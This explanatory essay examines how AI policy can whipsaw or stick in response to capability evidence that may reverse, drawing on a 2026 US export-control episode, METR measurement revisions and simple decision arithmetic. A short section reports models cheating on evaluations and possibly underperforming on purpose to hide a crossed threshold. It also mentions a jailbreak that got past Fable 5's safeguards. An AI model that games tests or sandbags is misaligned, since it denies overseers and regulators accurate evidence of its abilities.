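# When to Change AI Rules: Responding to Capability Evidence That May Reverse

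## How can AI policy change too often or too seldom?

Governments and AI companies base many of their rules for advanced AI on evidence about what the systems can do. A piece of such evidence, called a capability signal, may be a test score, a field experiment, an incident or a report of a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards). Signals can mislead, and people can later interpret them differently. On June 12, 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from the AI company Anthropic, after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), later tests showed that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

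That account favors the company that gave it. Before the controls ended, Anthropic had also built a new safeguard against the technique described in the report. Officials may have corrected a mistake, or they may have made Anthropic fix a real weakness. Either way, they tightened the rule and loosened it again within 18 days.

Whipsaw is the repeated reversal of a rule as the evidence, or people's reading of it, changes. It burdens firms in a different way than strictness does. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Politico report that AI executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation now considered his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Executives have reasons to complain about any restriction, but the comparison is plausible because a firm can plan around a demanding rule if it expects the rule to last.

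The opposite failure is stubbornness, which means keeping a rule, a promise or a refusal to act after the evidence that justified it has changed. The familiar example is a regulator who will not relax a restriction after tests show that the feared ability is absent, or that it is so common that restricting one product achieves nothing. A legislature is stubborn in the same sense if it declined to regulate AI models because they were weak and still declines once they are strong.

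This second form is harder to see because there is no outdated text to point to. Sometimes it is built into procedure. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or below a set likelihood. Officials who follow that procedure may have no occasion to reconsider a distant AI risk until it is close. For much the same reason, Transformer, an AI policy publication, argued in 2024 for regulating before harm occurs.

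### Two errors, and a cost outside the table

A regulator choosing between a strict rule and a lax one does not know for certain whether the danger exists, so the choice has four possible outcomes.

| | Strict rule | Lax rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger present** | Warranted protection | Missed warning: harm that a stricter rule might have prevented |
| **Danger absent** | False alarm: expense, delay and lost uses with no gain in safety | Warranted freedom |

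*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a related problem the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risks arrives slowly, so policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. This concern about acting early is somewhat broader than false alarms, because a government can be right that a danger exists and still choose a useless remedy. The table leaves out that possibility because it is based on the assumption that strict rules protect.

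The choice between a strict and a lax rule depends on how likely the danger is and how harmful each kind of error would be. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is present, *M* the loss from a missed warning and *F* the loss from a false alarm. A strict rule then has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*, and a lax rule has an expected loss of *pM*. The strict rule has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the loss from a missed warning is ten times the loss from a false alarm, the threshold is one in eleven, or about 9 percent.

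Two people can accept the same evidence, agree that the danger is improbable, and still want different rules because they weigh the harms differently. Participants in an expert meeting summarized in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* acknowledged that setting a threshold requires a value judgment about how safe is safe enough, even when the threshold is expressed as a number.

The probability is also hard to estimate. US aviation regulators can set a limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight-hours, but the same participants doubted that anyone could set a comparable figure for the most advanced AI, which is new, changes constantly and has little accident data. Capability tests can err toward either row of the table. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that a model that fails a test might pass with better prompting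 or more tools, while a model that passes might only have memorized similar problems.

The table also omits switching cost, the cost of changing a rule in either direction, whether or not the change is right. The US order of June 2026 covered only foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so the company cut off every customer. Some of that disruption came from how suddenly the rule changed and would have happened even if the danger had been real.

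Changing a rule causes a loss of its own, which affects when a regulator should change it. With the same ratio as above, suppose that a false alarm causes a loss of 1, a missed warning a loss of 10, and any change of rule a loss of 0.5. A regulator with a lax rule should now tighten it only when *p* rises above roughly 14 percent, and a regulator with a strict rule should relax it only when *p* falls below roughly 5 percent. Between those points, keeping the current rule gives the lower expected loss. A design has hysteresis when the level that switches a rule on is higher than the level that switches it off.

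The numbers are illustrative and assume that the new rule will last as long as the harms being compared. If the signal is likely to reverse, the regulator may soon incur the switching cost again, which is a reason to ask for stronger evidence before changing the rule. But anyone who prefers the present rule can abuse this reasoning by exaggerating the switching cost, making stubbornness look prudent.

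### Which rules can change, and how fast

Whether a rule is prone to swing or to stick depends a good deal on who has to agree to change it.

Companies control the most flexible rules. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing its most capable models and on the safeguards they require. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organization METR, counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve used capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the policy requires new safeguards. OpenAI, for example, set its "High" threshold for biology at the point where a model can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat.

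All twelve policies include provisions for revising them. A company can rewrite its framework, including the thresholds, as soon as its management agrees, which could take days or months. The law has begun to partly limit this freedom. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them define the thresholds.

Many frameworks contain if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specified measure if a specified capability appears. In the Carnegie Endowment's main example, a developer whose model could guide a malicious user through making a weapon of mass destruction may deploy it only in ways that reliably keep determined users from getting that advice, and must otherwise wait. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine policies and for halting development in eight.

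An if-then commitment allows a quick response without a rule change, because the developer's duties change when a model crosses a set threshold. The difficulty is then deciding whether the model has crossed it. Mengesha and colleagues observe that disagreement on this point can block action, that published thresholds differ substantially between developers, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm a crossing. A company can change a voluntary commitment itself. Regulators could also impose such commitments, and the time needed to change them would then depend on the law in question.

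A compute threshold avoids the testing problem by using training computation as a stand-in for capability. Legal duties apply to models trained with more than a set amount, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which makes it subject to the Act's rules on systemic risk. The threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms get more capability from the same computation, so the article directs the Commission, the EU's executive body, to amend it when necessary.

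The Commission does this through a delegated act, a measure that updates parts of a law without a new vote on the whole. The European Commission's *Article 97* requires it to consult experts from every member state first. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three more (paragraph 6). With drafting time added, a new threshold would probably take most of a year. Changing the number may not be enough. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested from Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, recommends that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as its value.

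Statutes are slower still. The Commission published its full draft of the AI Act in April 2021, negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, and the law was finished in June 2024, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. ChatGPT appeared during that process, and the original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The law takes full effect only in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

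Amending a statute can be quicker than writing one. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated July 8, amended the Act through a procedure that began in 2025. That is fast for European legislation, but far slower than the release of new models.

In the United States, a president can issue or revoke an executive order, a directive to federal agencies, in a day. *从自由放任到提前审查，美国政府对AI监管态度缘何U型转变？* (高, 2026), a chronology published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, shows how quickly such plans can change. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order, which had required AI companies to run safety tests and share the results with the government. On the morning of May 21, 2026, he called off that day's signing of an order that would have given the government 90 days to examine new frontier models before release. On June 2, he signed a nearly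 identical text that cut the 90 days to 30. The order ruled out mandatory licensing, but Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treated even this shorter version as a sharp turn for the administration.

Export controls, which restrict the supply of goods, software or technology to foreigners, can take effect within hours. The US Commerce Department administers them for commercial technology. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the directive at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, in a letter that gave no specific details of the security concern. It disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos the same day. Officials reportedly saw export controls as the quickest way to limit misuse, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning,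 Report Claims*.

The risk of repeated reversals is greatest where one office can act alone, as with export controls, executive orders and company policies. Statutes are more likely to change too seldom, because the many approvals needed to amend them make it hard to respond to sound evidence as well as misleading evidence. These are only tendencies, since a president can leave an outdated order in place for years, and a parliament can write a law that lets an agency adjust the details.

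### Three reasons for changing a rule

Sometimes new evidence arrives, such as a test result or an incident. The Amazon report was new evidence in June 2026.

At other times people reinterpret old evidence. When Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce what Fable 5 had done, the report stayed the same, but it gave much less reason to single out Fable 5. The line between new evidence and a new interpretation is not sharp, since Anthropic had to run new tests to reach its interpretation. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. More testing before a decision guards against a hasty interpretation, but even careful study of old results would not reveal an ability that a model does not yet have.

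A rule may also change because the government changes, or because those in power change their aims. Trump revoked the Biden order within days of taking office, which fits this description better than either of the others. The EU's 2026 amendments are a less obvious case. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers them largely cosmetic and thinks they mainly gave the EU more time. She notes that their promoters spoke of simplification, lighter burdens and European competitiveness. These aims can be defended, but they are not findings about what AI systems can do.

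A policy change is a response to capability signals only if new evidence, or a new reading of old evidence, prompts it. Better tests and well-placed thresholds can make those responses steadier, but they offer little protection against changes caused by an election or a lobbying campaign. A government that changes course for political reasons can easily cite a capability signal to justify the change.

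Real decisions mix these motives, and the June restrictions mixed all three. Officials had the new Amazon report, and a later reading made it look less alarming. They also had a quarrel with the company. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the Defense Department had earlier labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Adam Thierer, a fellow at a libertarian think tank, went further in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), charging that the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic". Thierer is an outsider inferring motive, though, and officials did have the Amazon report.

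The motives for lifting the controls are just as hard to separate. CyberScoop reported that the restrictions ended after weeks of negotiation and an agreement on new guardrails, so the comparison with weaker models may have persuaded officials, or the new safeguard or the company's promises of closer cooperation may have satisfied them. Bove adds that Anthropic was preparing to go public and had good reason to want good relations with Washington.

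Outsiders could judge such cases more easily if governments said in advance which findings would lead them to tighten or relax a rule. Anthropic noted after the episode that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on jailbreaks. Without one, critics can call any reversal political, officials can call it a response to the evidence, and the public has little to check either claim against.

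## Why does evidence about AI capabilities reverse?

A government that announces in advance which findings will change its rules still needs those findings to be reliable. Many findings about AI do not hold up, mostly because of ordinary measurement problems. METR has documented these problems unusually fully because it publishes corrections to its own results.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR gives a model a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, works out how long each takes a skilled person, and fits a curve relating this task length to the model's chance of success. The 50 percent time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which that chance is one half. For a task of length *t*, the estimated chance of success is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

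METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon compares AI with a new hire or a freelancer, not with an employee who knows the code, because the tasks are self-contained and the people METR times have no prior context for them. People often read the figure too broadly. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, many who share the chart of rising horizons imply that AI may soon replace a large part of human knowledge work.

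### Small samples

In 2025, METR's test suite had 170 tasks, of which only 14 would take a person eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 of that length, and removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on (METR, 2026). When it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the new suite, some changed by more than half, even though the models were the same.

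| Model | Earlier horizon in minutes (interval) | Revised horizon in minutes (interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

Most of the new figures fall inside the old confidence intervals, so readers of those intervals could have expected changes of this size. Even so, a rule that took effect at a time horizon of three hours would not have covered GPT-5 in 2025 but would have covered it in January 2026.

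In March METR found a mistake in its statistical model, and correcting it lowered the horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. METR (2026) then examined how much other reasonable modeling choices would matter. They mattered most for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours. The model occasionally failed very short tasks, which flattened the fitted curve so that it reached 50 percent success at a longer task length. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success lowered the estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though this change could only improve the model's record.

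The human times are also uncertain, because METR had measured them for only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, meaning how long the best horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single model's measured horizon, which is awkward for regulation because a capability threshold applies to one model at a time.

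Increasing an AI's time horizon by the same factor may not always mean the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

More tasks would help, but testers are short of both tasks and time. In its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, METR (2026) used five tasks and had access to the model for 10 business days. It called the work preliminary and said it did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. A regulator who wants to know what a model can do almost every time, rather than half the time, would need far more tasks. METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99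 percent horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each band of task lengths, with faults in well under 1 percent of them.

### Elicitation

A model's score depends on how hard testers work to draw out what it can do. This work, called elicitation, involves choosing the model's prompts, its tools and its scaffold, which is the program that lets it act step by step. Better elicitation can raise the score of a model that has not changed.

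METR saw a modest case of this when it moved to new testing software in January 2026 and ran five models on its old set of tasks with both versions. The time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes with the old software to 6.0 with the new, and o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78. Both models succeeded significantly more often with the old software, and METR suspects that the old software's scaffold happened to suit them better. The gap nearly disappeared on the enlarged set of tasks, so the choice of tasks mattered more here than the choice of software.

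A team with better tools can get a higher score from the same model a month after a low one. Regulators should therefore treat a finding that a model lacks some ability as provisional, and ask how hard the testers looked for it.

### Tests that models have outgrown or already seen

A benchmark is saturated when the best models complete nearly all of its tasks, so it can no longer show which of them is stronger. In March 2026, METR's suite contained no task longer than 30 hours. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Above that point, the score would give little idea whether a new model was slightly better than the last or several times better.

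Contamination can make a model look more capable than it is. If a benchmark's questions or answers are in the model's training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of skill. METR checked for this by leaving out the tasks it had made public, about 15 percent of the total. Most models' 50 percent horizons changed little, but Opus 4.6's dropped by 40 percent, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

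The difference between the two horizons may not be due to contamination, even though it looks that way. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning optimization problems, and Opus 4.6 did well on similar problems elsewhere. METR's analyst thought the scores were legitimate and attributed the difference to the small number of tasks. An outsider who saw only the two horizons could have made a convincing case for cheating.

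### Models that cheat or hold back

Models can also affect a test's result themselves, by finding a way to score without doing the task or by recognizing the test and doing worse on purpose. A model that did worse on purpose could keep its developer from noticing that it had crossed a capability threshold.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR checked whether the model had cheated or deliberately underperformed on its tests. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's written reasoning found many cases of cheating but led METR to think deliberate underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to establish that the results were not misleading. These checks depend on access from the developer, and they are reliable only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing and the developer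 answers candidly.

Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, while undetected underperformance makes it look less capable. To catch cheating, METR now has people review suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary. Underperformance is more worrying for safety rules because a model that holds back can get exactly the same score as one that lacks the ability.

### A slowdown that became a speed-up

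A sound test score may still be a poor guide to how well an AI does ordinary work. Test tasks are clearly defined and a computer can usually grade them, whereas real work involves colleagues, unwritten standards and old code. METR found that measured AI performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole.

The most widely discussed evidence of this gap appeared in July 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial at METR with 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, typically about two hours long, which were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI allowed,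 with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent longer.

Hardly anyone had expected this. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after the study they still believed the cut had been 20 percent. Economics experts had forecast a cut of 39 percent, and machine learning experts 38 percent.

Screen recordings and interviews suggested some reasons. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing the result to people working on small or unfamiliar projects, and said later models might well speed up even this group.

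METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers now took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, and METR called the data an unreliable signal.

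The design had stopped working because developers had come to depend on the tools under study. Some would not join if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they left out tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble telling how long each task took.

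The sample was therefore losing the people and tasks that AI helped most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimate, though nobody knows by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) explored this problem with a reanalysis that deliberately favored high values. It estimated a speed-up of about 20 percent, compared with roughly 6 percent overall in METR's data, but did not present the higher figure as a best guess.

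METR has since tried other methods. It surveyed people about their own gains from AI, but METR (2026) regards surveys as a flawed complement to other evidence because respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The developers who thought they had saved 20 percent are an example. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone worked on the same problem with AI, using a randomly assigned model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But the pilot compared the models only with each other, not with unaided work, and it used a single task.

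The 2025 trial estimated that AI made programmers 19 percent slower, and a later study estimated that it made them 18 percent faster. The tools had improved between the two studies, so each estimate could be right for its own period. An official who cited the 2025 trial in 2026 as proof that AI does not help programmers would have been relying on an outdated measurement, even if it was accurate when it was made.

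### How opinion swung between 2024 and 2026

Views of overall AI progress have moved back and forth more than the measurements have. In November 2024, Reuters, The Information and other outlets reported that leading developers were seeing smaller gains than they had hoped from training ever larger models. Many readers concluded that progress was stalling.

The next results pointed the other way. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, which uses more computation to reason before it answers. METR measured its horizon in April 2025 at about an hour and a half, compared with less than ten minutes for the 2023 versions of GPT-4. A month earlier, METR had reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

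Expectations rose accordingly, and GPT-5 disappointed many people when it came out in August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought a time horizon of eight hours possible by then, but METR's figure was a little over two. He concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, without a very large jump, and estimated that the doubling time had fallen from 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025.

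On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest AI time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she already considered her prediction much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its uncertainty interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

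By November 2026 many close observers expected very rapid progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further (RSI is recursive self-improvement). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts in response. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which roughly means that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. They added that they had written quickly and might have made modeling errors.

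Others, such as Naam (2026), read the late 2026 evidence differently. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compared benchmark-based horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had released about their internal work. For September, he estimated a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability, while OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes, or 133 times smaller. The comparison is indirect because Naam derived the longer horizon from an index of benchmark scores. He also complained that Anthropic had made METR redact the most compelling evidence in its study, which leaves outsiders unable to check the claim that prompted the new forecasts.

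METR's newest tests partly support each side. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to the suite, and the exponential trend continued for some abilities. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarized a report in MIT Technology Review. Naam himself calls current abilities impressive, and the remaining dispute is over how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to messier work.

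### What can truly move both ways

Through all these changes of opinion, the best available systems kept getting better. We would expect this because developers keep their old models and methods, so a disappointing new model does not take away what an earlier one could do. A company can withdraw a product, and a new version can be worse at some things, but it rarely becomes impossible to match the best earlier results.

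When an estimate of that best capability falls, it is therefore usually because either the earlier or the later estimate was wrong. The higher score may have come from cheating, or the lower one from poor elicitation. An official who wants to relax a rule because a model now seems weaker should be able to say which estimate was wrong and why. The amount of computation used to train a model doesn't change once the model is finished, but it is a poor proxy for capability.

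Evidence about safeguards can reverse even when no one has made a mistake. A filter may stop every known jailbreak in March, fail in April when somebody finds a new one, and work again in May after the developer fixes the filter. All three results can be correct, and extra care in March would not have prevented the reversal.

The risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools can also change while the model stays the same. It falls when rival products offer the same help or when defenders fix the flaws the model could exploit. It rises if those products disappear or if criminals find a new use for an old ability. Anthropic replied to the Fable 5 jailbreak report that weaker models could find the same flaws. That was a claim about added risk, and it did not imply that Fable 5 was less capable than the report had suggested.

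### How much one positive test should count

Some reversals would happen even with a good test and careful testers. Suppose 10 percent of new models have a dangerous capability, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 20 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 90 of those along with 180 of the 900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 270 flagged models are dangerous, so a positive result raises the probability of danger from 10 percent to 33 percent.

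Now a different team runs an equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first team's. This second test flags 81 of the 90 dangerous models and 36 of the 180 safe ones. Of the 117 models that both tests flag, 81 are dangerous, or 69 percent.

The probability depends heavily on whether the two tests err independently. If the new test gives the same wrong answers as the old one because it has the same flaw, it flags the same 270 models and the probability stays at 33 percent. If the tests share only some errors, so that the new one flags 81 of the dangerous models and repeats half of the 180 false alarms, the probability is 81 out of 171, or about 47 percent.

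Pieces of evidence about AI capabilities often aren't independent of each other. METR's revised suite shares many tasks with the original, so agreement between them is only partial confirmation. Naam points out that several famous forecasts build on METR's chart or its data. Treating the chart and the forecasts derived from it as separate pieces of evidence therefore counts the same evidence more than once.

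By the same arithmetic, the independent second test clears 153 of the 270 models flagged once, or 57 percent, so more than half of the first alarms will appear false. Nine of the 153 cleared models are dangerous, which leaves each with about a 6 percent probability of danger. The estimate for these models therefore rises from 10 percent to 33 after the first test and falls to about 6 after the second, even if everyone involved is careful and honest.

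Whether the regulator should change the rule in response to each result depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. With the illustrative losses used earlier, a regulator should tighten a lax rule when the probability is above roughly 14 percent and relax a strict one when it is below roughly 5 percent. The first positive result would justify tightening the rule, and the later negative would not quite justify relaxing it again. But if the regulator can get the second result within days, waiting for it may do less harm than imposing a rule that has a better than even chance of looking mistaken a week later.

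All of this depends on the starting estimate of how many models are dangerous, which for a new kind of danger is mostly judgment. If 1 percent of models were dangerous, one positive result would raise the probability that a model is dangerous to just 4 percent. Two experts can therefore agree on every property of a test, see the same result and still disagree about whether it warrants a restriction.

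## Why did the US restrict two AI models in June 2026 and release them 18 days later?

In June 2026, US officials had to decide how much weight to give one report of a jailbreak. They had no published standard for such decisions.

### From deregulation to voluntary testing

After President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI safety in January 2025, his officials mostly worked to remove AI rules. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, writes in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that a draft executive order leaked in late 2025 called catastrophic AI risk a "purely speculative suspicion".

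Anthropic unsettled this policy in April 2026 when it announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners so that they could use the model to fix security holes, under a program called Project Glasswing. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with financial executives. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves new medicines. The legal news site Mondaq reports that the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing on April 30, but by June 2 Anthropic had added 150 organizations (Fortune, 2026).

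Officials meanwhile drafted an order for voluntary testing. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the signing on May 21, about three hours before it was due. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had phoned the president that morning, reportedly to warn that voluntary review could become licensing and help China catch up. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that blocking such a mild order would leave the government without an orderly process, and that it would then overreach when a serious AI cyber threat arrived. Seventeen days after they published, Anthropic received the directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

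*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

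Clause 3(c) states that nothing in "this section" authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. The clause limits only what officials may do under that section of the order, and another provision preserves the powers that departments already have by law. The order's wording therefore left the Commerce Department free to use export controls, which it did ten days later.

Critics objected to the order for opposite reasons. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who objected that a voluntary order does almost nothing to protect Americans, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thought the order was not really voluntary.

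### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to vetted partners. It released Fable 5 to the public with much stricter safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like harmful hacking. Anthropic says it tested these safeguards with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute before the launch. A source close to the company said that officials knew of the planned release and did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

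On the evening of June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money by raising the alarm. The government may have prompted the call. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

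On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic said that on a 1 p.m. call, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" it did not explain. The export-control letter arrived early that evening, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

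The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its most likely legal basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China. It had never before used the power against every foreign national, including those living in the United States and working at Anthropic.

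Talks in Washington on June 15 ended without a deal. Officials still believed that users could disable some of the model's guardrails, according to a news report excerpted in the University of Georgia's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*. The same day, dozens of cybersecurity experts published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, CyberScoop reported.

On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. In a letter to Anthropic, Lutnick reportedly wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on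 future releases and report malicious activity.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

While the controls were still in force, the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

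OpenAI complied on June 26, the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, by offering GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had expected some kind of staggered release, but not approval of each customer. The company said the model was below the "critical" level in its own safety framework and was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In its announcement, OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step but said such a process should not become the "long-term default".

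The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, then ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9. Officials denied approving anything. A White House official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted", and that the June 2 order bars mandatory licensing. But a week earlier, Lutnick had used the word "approve" about Fable 5.

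OpenAI called its decision voluntary, and unlike Anthropic it had received no legal order. But it made the decision two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to shut down its two best models. One person familiar with the Anthropic case told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now risk a fight with the White House.

### What the Amazon report showed

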